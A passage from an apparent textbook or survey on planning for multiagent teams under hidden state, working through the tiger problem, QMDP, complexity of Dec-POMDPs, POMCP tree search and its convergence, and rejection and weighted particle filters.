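A team that listens twice in every case has four reports and can follow the majority. At least three of the four are right with probability 0.8905, at least three are wrong with probability 0.0120, and with probability 0.0975 the reports are tied and the team listens once more. Its expected reward is

$$-4+0.8905\times20-0.0120\times50-0.0975\times2\approx13.02$$

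The second plan is better, so $W_3\approx13.02$. If the team opened a door early, it could only waste the remaining step, so it does better to use that step for a second pair of reports.

With a longer horizon, a team that opens a door early has time for another round, so with three or more steps left it should open as soon as two reports agree. For $k\ge4$ this gives a simple rule:

$$W_k=-2+0.745\,(17.886+W_{k-2})+0.255\,W_{k-1}$$

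Starting from $W_2$ and $W_3$, the rule gives 22.70, 26.81, 35.07, 40.24 and 47.72 for four to eight steps. The eight-step value agrees with the 47.717 that *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* reports from an exact planner.

There is no such short calculation for agents that can't share what they hear. Suppose they have two steps and have used the first to listen. If each then opens the door opposite the sound it heard, they choose different doors about a quarter of the time, and their expected reward for that step is $-12.175$. They do better to listen again, which is their best option and gives a total of $-4$ over the two steps. In the table, the last column's values for three and four steps come from Oliehoek and colleagues, and those for eight and ten come from *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*.

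| Steps | State visible | Observations pooled | Observations separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 40 | 10.82 | −4 |
| 3 | 60 | 13.02 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 22.70 | 4.80 |
| 8 | 160 | 47.72 | 12.22 |
| 10 | 200 | 60.51 | 15.18 |

At eight steps, the first two columns of values differ by about 112. This is how much reward a team that communicates perfectly loses because the state is hidden, and therefore the most it should give up for a sensor that always showed where the tiger was. Most of this loss comes from the time spent listening. Over a long run the team earns about 6.5 per step instead of 20, and it would earn only about 7.4 even if it never opened the wrong door after two agreeing reports.

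At eight steps, pooling observations raises the team's value by about 35.5, so a perfect communication channel is worth at most that much to the agents. Without sharing, each agent must consider both where the tiger is and what its partner heard, because opening different doors carries a penalty of 100. More time can also lower the team's value. With separate observations, it falls from 5.19 at three steps to 4.80 at four, because the team has to act in the extra step and even listening carries a penalty of 2.

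The sizes of these gaps are specific to this problem and its rewards. In the firefighting problem with three houses and five steps, for example, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* reports values of $-6.98$ for pooled observations and $-7.07$ for separate ones.

### QMDP, or planning as if the state were about to appear

Since the MMDP is so much easier to solve, it is tempting to solve it and then adapt the result to a hidden state. QMDP, a method due to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, does this in the simplest way. It takes the optimal action values $Q^*(s,a)$ for the visible state and averages them over the belief:

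$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a)=\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

The team then takes the joint action with the highest average. The planner still has to track the belief but doesn't have to plan over beliefs.

To see what this leaves out, we can write the average as an immediate reward plus a future value:

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a)=\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}\Pr(s'\mid b,a)\,V^*(s')$$

The exact equation for a belief has the same first term as QMDP's, but its second term averages over joint observations and uses the value of the belief that follows each one. QMDP uses the value of the next state itself, as if the team would see that state before its next choice. It accounts for present uncertainty, since a joint action that is disastrous in one likely state gets a low average. But its formula doesn't include the observation function, so two joint actions with the same rewards and the same effects on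 the state get the same value, even if one reveals the state and the other reveals nothing.

In the tiger problem, QMDP is close to optimal, earning the team about 47.52 over eight steps against an optimum of 47.72. With the state visible, each future step is worth 20 whatever the team does now, so QMDP only compares immediate rewards. At an even belief, listening has the best immediate reward, $-2$, so the team listens. When two reports agree on the tiger's door, opening the other door has an expected immediate reward of 17.9, so the team opens it. This policy differs from the optimal one only with two steps left, when the team opens a door instead of collecting a second pair of reports.

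But it listens only because listening is the cheapest thing to do. Suppose we add a joint action "wait" that costs 1, leaves the tiger where it is and tells the agents nothing. With eight steps left and an even belief, QMDP gives these values:

- wait: $-1+7\times20=139$
- listen: $-2+7\times20=138$
- open the same door together: $-15+7\times20=125$

The team waits. The belief is still even at the next step, so waiting comes out ahead again, and so on to the end. The planner predicts a total of 139 and the team gets $-8$. With no fixed end, it would wait forever. An exact planner pays the extra 1 to listen, because the value of its next choice depends on what the agents hear, and over eight steps it earns about 48.0. (This is slightly more than without the new action, because the team can now wait instead of listening when it is undecided in the last step.)

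One step of exact lookahead is enough to repair this example. A planner that follows the belief through one real observation, and only then uses QMDP, sees that two agreeing reports would make it worth opening a door. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, analyse this remedy for a single agent, and the reduction of an MPOMDP to a single-agent POMDP carries their result over to a team. They measure the weakness of QMDP by

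$$\Xi=\max_b\Big(\sum_{s}b(s)V^*(s)-\max_{a}\sum_{s}b(s)Q^*(s,a)\Big)$$

This is the most the team could lose by having to choose one joint action for all the states it considers possible, instead of the best one for each. With the "wait" action it is 21 in the tiger problem, the difference between earning 20 and paying 1. Tan and Xu prove that after $d$ steps of exact lookahead, the error in the computed value is at most

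$$\frac{\gamma^{d+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\Xi$$

Each further step of lookahead thus multiplies the bound by $\gamma$. In a single-agent version of the tiger problem with $\gamma=0.8$, the error fell from 0.314 with no lookahead to 0.022 with twelve steps, which matches the predicted rate. Each step takes more computation for a team, because the tree grows by a factor equal to the number of joint actions times the number of joint observations. That factor is 36 for the two agents of the original tiger problem. With ten agents, it would be $3^{10}\times2^{10}$, or about 60 million.

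Tan and Xu show that QMDP can be good enough on its own even when the team isn't nearly certain of the state. Uncertainty about a feature of the state does no harm if the feature doesn't affect the values. They also point to a standard class of control problems, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, in which the QMDP policy is optimal even though the controller never learns the state exactly. QMDP does badly when the team has to take extra actions to get information. In the problem of heaven and hell, QMDP counts the penalty for visiting the priest but gives the priest's answer no value, so it provides no reason to go. If the priest is several moves away, one step of lookahead doesn't help either, because the tree has to be deep enough to contain the visit.

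A similar problem arises when a planner for a Dec-POMDP uses MPOMDP values, which assume that the agents will pool their observations. Oliehoek and his co-authors point out that such a planner no longer undervalues information about the state, but can still undervalue actions that would let one agent find out what another has observed.

### How hard the models are in theory

We can also use complexity theory to compare the models by how the worst-case time or memory needed for planning grows with the size of the input. To do this, we state planning as a yes-or-no question: given the tables of a model, a horizon and a number $K$, is there a policy with an expected total reward of at least $K$?

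*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the complexity of the question for finite horizons. For an MDP the question is P-complete, so an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, and it is among the hardest questions for which this is true. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved both of these results in 1987. Bernstein and his co-authors showed that for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents the question is NEXP-complete. That result dates from 2000, according to Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Because NEXP is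 known to be larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

These results assume that the horizon is smaller than the number of states and that each probability and reward fits into a fixed number of bits. For the Dec-POMDP, the number of agents is also fixed in advance. The horizon needs some such limit because writing a horizon of a billion adds only ten digits to the input, but an algorithm that goes through the steps one by one would take far longer than the input's length suggests.

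The proof for Dec-POMDPs shows why planning is so much harder when agents have separate information. Bernstein and colleagues take a puzzle that is itself NEXP-complete, covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, and turn it into a planning problem for two agents. Each agent sees only one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it. The team is penalised if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Because neither agent sees the other's square, they can be sure to avoid the penalty only if they have agreed on a complete and consistent tiling beforehand. If they could pool their observations, they would both know the two squares and could name two tiles that fit.

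A second proof in the same paper takes any two-agent Dec-POMDP and adds a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action and no way to communicate with the others. The joint observation now reveals the state, but the problem is as hard as before because the third agent can't share what it sees. If it could, the same tables would describe an MMDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes one increase in complexity class to partial observability and another to decentralisation, and finds that a channel that makes all observations public removes the second. Goldman and Zilberstein identify special classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from P to NEXP, including some that an algorithm can solve optimally in polynomial time.

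An MMDP is an MDP with joint actions, so it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its tables. But the tables have entries for every joint action, so they grow exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 states and twenty agents that have three actions each, the transition table alone has about 35 trillion entries, which is too many even for an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the table's size. The MPOMDP has the same problem. Spaan and colleagues give this exponential growth as one reason not to plan for the team as a single agent, even when communication is free.

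A shorter description of the problem doesn't make it easier to solve. Suppose 100 agents each choose red or blue, once, and the team earns 1 for every pair on a given list that chooses different colours. There is only one state, every agent sees it, and nothing is random. The list has at most 4,950 pairs, so the whole problem fits on a few pages. Finding the best joint action is still the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A table of the rewards for every joint action would have $2^{100}$ entries, and a program could read through it and pick the largest in time polynomial in the table's size.

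## POMCP: tree search over histories

Exact lookahead from a belief needs a branch for every joint action and every joint observation, which is too many for all but the smallest teams. Monte Carlo tree search builds only the parts of the tree that its simulations reach. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) is the standard version for hidden states. It adapts UCT, an algorithm for visible states.

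### UCT, the version for a visible state

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári set out to improve on the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues, which runs the simulator equally often for every action. They reasoned that ignoring half of the actions at every level of a tree of depth $D$ would cut a planner's work by a factor of $2^D$. The planner doesn't know in advance which half to ignore, so UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) uses the results of earlier simulations to choose which actions to try in later ones.

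Each simulation starts in the current state and has four stages:

1. Selection. In a state that is already in the tree, choose an action by the UCB1 rule below, run the simulator, and move to the state it returns.
2. Expansion. On reaching a state that is not in the tree, add a node for it.
3. Rollout. From there, choose actions by some simple policy, often uniformly at random, until the problem ends or further rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
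4. Backup. Go back along the path and, for each action taken, include the total discounted reward from that point on in the action's average.

The UCB1 rule comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to keep trying all of them to learn which is best, but every coin spent on a poor machine is a loss. UCT treats each node as a separate bandit problem. Let $N(s)$ be the number of visits to state $s$, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried action $a$ there, and $Q(s,a)$ the average return. UCB1 picks the action that maximises

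$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others, so no action is neglected forever. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action once at a node before the averages affect its choice. *POrTAL* (2025) lists this requirement among POMCP's weaknesses, and it is worse for a team, because the search must try every joint action.

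Sparse sampling passes the highest action value up a level, whereas UCT passes up the average of all returns, including those from poor actions. The average still approaches the best action's value because poor actions receive a shrinking share of the visits. In artificial two-player games with $B$ moves per turn and $D$ turns, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations UCT needed to identify the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, while the number of possible games grows as $B^D$.

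UCT keeps its statistics per state and depth. If two simulations reach the same state by different routes in the same number of steps, they update the same averages.

### POMCP step by step

When the state is hidden, the team can't look up an action by state, so a tree of states would be of no use to it. Silver and Veness built the tree from histories instead. For a team these are joint histories, as in the version that Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, describe. A node for the history $h$ has a visit count $N(h)$, a set of particles $B(h)$, and a count $N(ha)$ and an average return $V(ha)$ for each joint action $a$. The planner then works as follows:

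1. Draw a state $s$ at random from the particles at the root, which stand for the team's current belief.
2. At a history that is already in the tree, choose the joint action with the highest $V(ha)+c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(ha)}$.
3. Give $s$ and $a$ to the simulator, which returns a next state $s'$, a joint observation $o$ and a reward. Move to the history $hao$ and continue from $s'$.
4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add a node for it and finish the simulation with a rollout.
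5. Go back up the path. At each node, add the simulation's state at that point to the particles, increase the counts by one, and update the average return of the joint action taken.
6. When time runs out, stop simulating and pick the joint action at the root with the highest average return, without the bonus.
7. Once the agents have carried it out and shared their observations, make the node for the real joint history the new root. Its particles are the new belief. Discard the rest of the tree and go back to step 1.

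Each simulation thus follows one definite state, as if the state were visible. The state determines what the simulator returns, but the search chooses joint actions using averages over all the simulations that have passed through the same history, whatever their states. POMCP therefore avoids QMDP's mistake of valuing the future as if the team were about to see the state.

### Two simulations of the tiger problem

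In the two-agent tiger problem with an even belief, two steps left and no discounting, the total reward ranges from −202 to 40, so let $c$ be the difference, 242. (Silver and Veness likewise set $c$ to the difference between the highest and lowest returns in trial runs.) Suppose the search has visited the root 45 times and tried each of the nine joint actions five times. "Both listen" has the highest average return, −40, and "both open left" is next with −55. Because the counts are equal, the bonuses are equal, and UCB1 picks "both listen".

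In the first simulation, the planner draws "tiger left". Both agents listen, for a reward of −2, and the simulator returns the joint observation ⟨left, right⟩, so the first agent hears the tiger on the left and the second hears it on the right. No earlier simulation has produced this history, so the search adds a node for it and does a rollout. With one step left, the rollout is a single random joint action, in which the first agent happens to listen and the second opens the right door. The treasure is there, so the reward is 9 and the total return is 7. The average for "both listen" rises from −40 to −32.2.

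In the second simulation, the planner draws "tiger right". "Both listen" still has the highest score, and the simulator returns ⟨left, right⟩ again, so the simulation reaches the node that the first one added, although the tiger is now behind the other door. The search has not tried any joint action at this node yet, so it picks one, say "both open left". The team gets the treasure for a reward of 20, which makes the total return 18. On the way back up, the search stores "tiger right" as a particle at that node, gives "both open left" an average of 20 there, and raises the average for "both listen" at the root to −25.

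| At the root | Before the first | Before the second | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen: tries | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Both listen: average return | −40.0 | −32.2 | −25.0 |
| Both listen: average plus bonus | 171.2 | 161.1 | 154.5 |
| Both open left: tries | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both open left: average return | −55.0 | −55.0 | −55.0 |
| Both open left: average plus bonus | 156.2 | 156.8 | 157.4 |

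Both simulations went well, but the third will still try "both open left" because the exploration bonus for listening has fallen by more than listening's average return has risen.

The average of 20 at the new node is much too high, because after two different reports the belief is still even and opening a door together is worth −15. Simulations with the tiger on the left will reach the same node just as often and get −50 for the same joint action, which will bring the average down to about −15. In a tree of states, the two kinds of simulation would go to separate nodes. The search would then find a treasure door worth 20 at each, but the team couldn't tell which node it was at.

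At the root, by contrast, the average for listening is far below the correct value of 10.8. Most of the simulations behind it chose their last joint action at random, which gives an average reward of about −46. As the tree grows, UCB1 replaces these random choices with good ones, and the average rises.

The choice of $c$ can matter. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) gives 110 as the correct value for the single-agent tiger problem, where opening a door yields a reward of +10 or −100. It tests methods for detecting POMCP's mistakes on runs with $c$ lowered to 85, 65 and 40.

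### What changes if the observation is the state

Now suppose that every agent sees the state, so that the simulator returns $o=s'$, and that the team knows the state it starts in. POMCP runs without any change to its code, but several of its steps no longer do anything useful:

| Step of POMCP | Hidden state | Observation is the state |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a state at the root | Varies between simulations | Always the current state |
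| Choose a joint action by UCB1 | Averages cover all states that fit the history | Same rule, but the averages cover one state |
| Run the simulator | Returns $s'$, $o$ and a reward | Same, but $o$ repeats $s'$ |
| Move to the next history | One branch per joint observation | One branch per next state |
| Add a node and do a rollout | As described above | Same |
| Store the state at each node | The particles form a belief | The particles are copies of one state |
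| Update counts and averages | As described above | Same |
| Make the real history the root | Its particles are the new belief | Its particles repeat what the team has just seen |

When the team can see the state, POMCP's selection, rollout and backup steps are those of UCT, and its belief steps have no effect. If a real outcome never came up in the search, the team can start a new tree from the state it sees. If the state were hidden, the missing node would leave the team with no particles, the most direct form of particle deprivation.

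When the state is visible, POMCP differs from Kocsis and Szepesvári's UCT only in that it doesn't merge repeated states. Two histories that end in the same state have separate nodes in its tree. Suppose two robots on a large open grid can each move in four directions, and every move succeeds. After ten steps there are about $10^{12}$ possible joint histories, but only 14,641 pairs of squares where the robots can be. UCT shares its results among all the routes to the same pair, whereas POMCP estimates values separately for each route. POMCP still converges, but it may need many more simulations.

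### Why POMCP converges

Convergence here means that the estimated values approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. Silver and Veness prove this by turning the hidden-state problem into one that UCT can already solve. They define an MDP whose states are histories. Writing $b_h$ for the belief after history $h$, its transition probabilities are

$$\Pr(hao\mid h,a)=\sum_{s\in S} b_h(s)\sum_{s'\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid a,s')$$

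The reward is $\rho(b_h,a)$, as in the belief MDP. The only difference between the two MDPs is that this one treats histories with the same belief as different states. Every policy has the same value in this MDP as in the original problem. UCT could therefore run on it directly, but it would need a simulator that takes a history and returns the next one, which is usually slower and harder to write than a simulator that takes a state. UCT could also run on beliefs, but it would have to update the belief at every simulated step. POMCP avoids both the history simulator and these belief updates through what Amato and Oliehoek call root sampling: it draws a state once per simulation, at the root, and uses the ordinary simulator for the steps that follow.

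Root sampling works only if simulations reach each history as often as the formula gives, which can be checked by counting. Suppose 10,000 simulations of the tiger problem start from an even belief and both agents listen. The tiger is on the left in about 5,000 of them, and both agents hear "left" in 72.25% of these, or about 3,612. The tiger is on the right in the other 5,000, and both agents hear "left" in 2.25% of these, or about 112. About 3,725 simulations therefore reach the history in which both hear "left", and the tiger is on the left in 97% of them. This matches the belief of 0.9698 that Bayes' rule gave earlier, but the planner only sorted simulations by what the agents heard, without using Bayes' rule or the observation function.

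The same holds at every depth, as long as the search chooses joint actions based only on the history. If it chose "both listen" more often when the tiger was on the left, the proportions would be wrong. Silver and Veness prove that for any policy based on histories, POMCP's simulations produce each history with the same probability as the derived MDP. They then use UCT's convergence result to show that $V(h)$ converges to the optimal value, with an expected error that shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. Their proof covers finite horizons, but they expect it to extend to discounted problems without a fixed end.

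### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that the planner draws its states from the true belief at the root. It can do this for the first decision by drawing from $b_0$, but afterwards it draws from a finite set of particles. Suppose the true belief gives probability 0.9698 to the tiger being on the left, and the root has ten particles drawn from that belief. With probability 0.74, all ten have the tiger on the left. The planner then values opening the right door together at 20 instead of 17.9, however long it searches, because the simulations converge to the optimal value for the wrong belief. Silver and Veness note that the particles approach the true belief as their number grows, but their theorem doesn't give a sufficient number.

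The theorem also depends on a result for UCT whose proof has a gap. The bonus in UCB1 comes from a bound for independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a tree, an action's returns depend on choices further down, which change as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for this drift and argued that the average returns still converge quickly enough. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the argument uses a lemma requiring a kind of independence that the returns don't have. The published proof therefore does not establish convergence, even though the search keeps trying every action.

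Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the bonus. In the notation used here, theirs is proportional to

$$\frac{N(h)^{1/4}}{N(ha)^{1/2}}$$

After 10,000 visits to a node and 100 tries of an action, the new bonus is 1, compared with 0.30 for UCB1, so the search explores more. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the repaired proof was for deterministic problems. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the underlying bounds to actions with random outcomes. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) used the new bonus in POMCP. For a fixed horizon, it bounds the probability that the estimate at the root is off by more than a given amount after any number of simulations.

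The bound assumes that every observation that can occur has at least some minimum probability, and its constants depend on this minimum and on the number of actions. Both make the constants worse for a large team, which has more joint actions and less likely joint observations. If ten agents listen in the tiger problem and the team is almost certain where the tiger is, the probability that all ten mishear is only about $6\times10^{-9}$.

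Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) analyses a chain of choices in which the agent can either stop and take a reward or go on. Each stop gives a slightly smaller reward than the one before, but the highest reward is at the end. A search with the same form of bonus as the repaired one keeps returning to the early stops. For a chain of 25 steps, it needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations to reach the end even once, whereas trying every path would take about 34 million. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) derives an even worse bound for UCT's logarithmic bonus on a problem of this kind. These are worst cases, built so that every early result favours the wrong choice, but they show why we can infer little from a convergence theorem about how good a plan will be after one second of search.

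### The experiments of 2010

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three single-agent problems. In RockSample, a robot explores a square grid containing valuable and worthless rocks. It can examine a rock from a distance with an unreliable sensor, and it must collect the valuable ones and leave on the east side. RockSample (11, 11) has an 11 by 11 grid and 11 rocks. The online planners had one second per action, and SARSOP, an offline planner, had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance. The table gives average discounted rewards.

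| | RockSample (7, 8) | RockSample (11, 11) | RockSample (15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 12,544 | 247,808 | 7,372,800 |
| HSVI-BFS, an earlier online planner | 21.46 | – | – |
| SARSOP | 21.39 | 21.56 | – |
| Rollouts without a tree | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |
| POMCP | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |

POMCP could run on the largest problem, which the earlier planners could not, and it needed only a simulator, while they used a compact description of the probabilities. It did not beat them on the problems they could handle. It also had help from preferred actions. The planner counted the good and bad sensor readings for each rock, restricted its rollouts to sensible moves, and gave these moves a high starting value in the tree. Rollouts without a tree used the same knowledge about the rocks but earned half as much or less, so the tree made a large difference on this problem.

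In Battleship, the planner fires at a 10 by 10 grid until it has sunk every hidden ship. The problem has about $10^{18}$ states, 100 actions and two observations, hit or miss. On average, POMCP finished more than 50 shots sooner than random play, and more than 25 sooner than random play limited to squares where a ship could be. But rollouts without a tree did almost as well. Silver and Veness explain that the shots differ little in value while the returns vary a great deal, so the search learns little about which shots are better.

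The largest problem in the POMCP experiments is a version of PacMan with about $10^{56}$ states. The player can't see the whole maze and gets ten bits at each step, such as whether a ghost is in a direct line or food is nearby. POMCP scored about 260 points on average, against 130 for rollouts without a tree. Preferred actions, such as moving away from visible ghosts, raised these scores to over 300 and 230.

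These results made POMCP the usual starting point for later planners, and they support the view that the number of states need not limit the search. They provide much less evidence that the search can handle many actions. PacMan has four actions and Battleship has 100, while ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. In one second, that would try each of these joint actions only a few times at the root and hardly at all below it.

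### Later changes to the method

POMCP treats two histories as unrelated even if they lead to the same belief, as many do in the tiger problem, so the search learns the same thing many times over. You, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, merge such histories. Their planner, POMCGS, still runs simulations and chooses actions by UCB1, but it builds a graph instead of a tree. When it first tries an action at a node, it runs the simulator from the node's particles thousands of times, sorts the resulting states by observation, and so gets a well-estimated belief for each branch. It then looks for an existing node whose belief $b'$ is close to the new belief $b$:

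$$\sum_{s\in S}|b(s)-b'(s)|\le\xi$$

If there is one, the branch leads to that node, even if it is at a different depth. Otherwise the planner adds a new node. You et al. used a threshold $\xi$ of 0.1 for small and medium-sized problems and 0.3 for large ones. In their tests, a higher threshold led to fewer iterations but a worse plan, because the planner merged beliefs that required different actions.

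When the state is visible, this sum is 0 for two beliefs concentrated on the same state and 2 for two concentrated on different states. Graph search then merges exactly the repeated states, which restores the sharing that UCT has and POMCP lacks.

POMCGS also differs from POMCP by computing its whole graph offline. The agent then only follows the graph, which suits robots with little computing power. On RockSample (15, 15), six hours of planning gave an average reward of 16.28, while two online planners with three seconds per step, POMCPOW and DESPOT, averaged 16.57 and 18.32. In Laser Tag, where a robot chases a moving target using eight distance readings, POMCGS averaged only −19.42, while the online planners averaged about −9. An offline planner has to prepare for every observation, and Laser Tag has about 1.5 million. You et al. grouped similar observations to reduce that number, and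 they suspect that either this grouping or the merging of beliefs removed distinctions the robot needed. A team would face a similar difficulty, because ten agents with four observations each have about a million joint observations. Whether the graph search converges to an optimal plan is an open question.

Other work changes when a simulation receives a reward. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, plan for tasks such as "visit this place again and again and never enter that one". Success in these tasks depends on what the agent can guarantee given its belief, whereas POMCP rewards individual sampled states. They therefore record at each node which states are possible after that history. They reward a simulation only if a single policy is certain to succeed from every state in a set of possible states that includes the simulation's own.

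The need to try every action at every node has also led to more radical changes. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, report that online planners that do this tend to perform poorly when the agent has to look more than about 15 steps ahead. Their planner samples sequences of actions from a reference policy, which a fast motion planner supplies, and the objective includes a penalty for departing from that policy. With the penalty, the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation becomes a kind of average. For a finite set of actions it is

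$$V(b)=\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\sum_{a\in A}\bar\pi(a\mid b)\,e^{\eta\,Q(b,a)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the reference policy and a larger $\eta$ makes the penalty weaker. A planner can estimate an average from a sample, so the accuracy depends on how many actions it samples and not on how many there are. In robot problems that required up to 3,000 steps of lookahead, Liang and colleagues' planner succeeded more often than POMCP and the other planners they tested, in some cases several times as often. The price is that it solves the problem with the penalty, whose best plan may differ from that of the original problem, and a poor reference policy makes the difference larger.

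## Tracking a team's belief with particles

POMCP starts every simulation from a particle at the root, so the quality of its particles limits the quality of its plans. Silver and Veness chose the simplest kind of particle filter, which weights all particles equally. After the team takes a joint action and shares its observations, the filter picks an old particle at random and runs the simulator on it with the same joint action. It keeps the resulting state as a new particle if the simulated joint observation matches the real one, and discards it otherwise. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017) explain in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the filter repeats this until it has $K$ new particles, and that the belief in each state is then the share of particles in that state.

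This method, rejection sampling, needs only a simulator. Like POMCP's search, it samples states in the proportions given by Bayes' rule without computing the probabilities. POMCP gets many of its new particles without extra simulation, because the states stored at the node for the real joint history come from earlier simulations that matched that history.

But the test requires exact equality, and a joint observation has one part for every agent.

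### How many particles survive

Suppose $n$ agents listen for the tiger, and each hears the correct side with probability 0.85. If a particle has the tiger on the correct side, an agent's simulated report matches its real one when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$. All $n$ reports match with probability $0.745^n$.

| Agents | Probability of a match | Expected survivors out of 1,000 particles |
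|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.555 | 555 |
| 10 | 0.0527 | 53 |
| 64 | 0.0000000066 | 0.0000066 |

With 64 agents, the filter would need about 150 million particles to expect even one survivor.

These figures are averages over everything the agents might hear, and steps in which few or no agents mishear raise them. With ten agents, about 197 of the 1,000 particles survive if nobody mishears, about 35 if one agent does, and about six if two do. In 18% of steps, three or more agents mishear, and then at most one particle survives on average.

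A filter that keeps simulating until it has $K$ matches becomes slow instead. A joint observation with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ simulations on average to reproduce, and the team receives it with probability $p$. Each of the $2^n$ possible joint observations therefore adds $p \times 1/p = 1$ to the overall average, so the filter needs an average of $2^n$ simulations per particle. For ten agents and 1,000 particles that is about a million simulations, and for 64 agents it is about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for a single particle. More accurate sensors don't lower this average unless they are perfect, because rarer mistakes take more simulations to reproduce.

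The particles stored in the tree are even scarcer, because they come only from simulations that began with the joint action the team took. Even if a search for ten agents had tried that joint action 100 times, only about five of those simulations would match what the agents then heard.

If no particle survives, which is called particle deprivation, the planner has no belief to plan from. Amato and Oliehoek mention that it can then restart from the initial belief or switch to a policy that ignores the history, such as choosing actions at random. In the experiments of Galesloot and colleagues, a planner whose filter fails acts at random from then on. A low score in such a test may therefore be due to early filter failure rather than poor search.

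### A sharper belief is harder to sample

The rejection filter fails at the first step for a team of 64 agents, even though having more observers should make the team's problem easier. If two agents both hear "left", there is still a 3% chance that the tiger is on the right. If nine out of ten agents hear "left", that chance is about one in a million. A team of 64 will almost always know where the tiger is after listening once, so its problem is very nearly an MMDP.

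In the tiger problem, the filter fails because its matching test is too strict. It keeps a particle only if the tiger is on the correct side and the same agents mishear in the simulation as in reality. Knowing which agents misheard gives the team no further information about the tiger, but the filter rejects almost every correct particle because different agents misheard in its simulation.

Rejection can also fail when there are few possible observations, if the hidden state never changes. In Battleship, every shot is either a hit or a miss, but the ships don't move, so an update can remove arrangements of ships from the set of particles but can't add any. After enough shots, the results may rule out every arrangement sampled at the start.

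### Adding fresh particles

Silver and Veness's remedy, which they call reinvigoration, was to make new particles by altering old ones. After a search with $n$ simulations, they added $n/16$ such particles. In Battleship, an alteration swapped two ships of different sizes, put two smaller ships where a larger one had been, or moved up to four ships. The planner kept the result if it was legal. In PacMan, an alteration moved one or two ghosts to random places, and the planner kept the result if it was consistent with the last observation.

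The planner's designer has to invent these alterations for each problem, and the new particles don't come from the true belief. In the tiger problem, for example, two agents that have listened twice and heard "left" every time should put the probability of "tiger left" at 0.999, so about 999 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left. The obvious alteration is to move the tiger to the other side. After a search with 1,600 simulations, the filter would add 100 particles, nearly all with the tiger on the right, and the belief would fall to 0.91. The planner would then estimate the value of opening the right door together at 13.6 instead of 19.9. Checking the new particles against the last observation wouldn't help, because the agents can mishear, so they could have heard the same thing with the tiger on either side.

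A stricter check would compare each new particle with the whole joint history, but the planner would then have to find states that pass. Corso, Bigeard and Kochenderfer (2025) likewise say in *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* that adding particles in general is practical only if suitable states are easy to generate.

### Weighting particles by likelihood

A weighted filter never asks a particle to reproduce the observation. It uses the simulator, or the transition function, only to move each particle to a new state $s'$. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the real joint observation in that state:

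$$w'\propto w\,O(o\mid a,s')$$

Finally it divides all the weights by their sum. The belief in a state is the total weight of the particles in it.

Suppose we draw ten particles from an even belief, and four have the tiger on the left and six have it on the right. Two agents listen, and both hear "left".

| | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of both reports | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
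| New weight of each particle | 0.239 | 0.0074 |
| Total weight | 0.955 | 0.045 |

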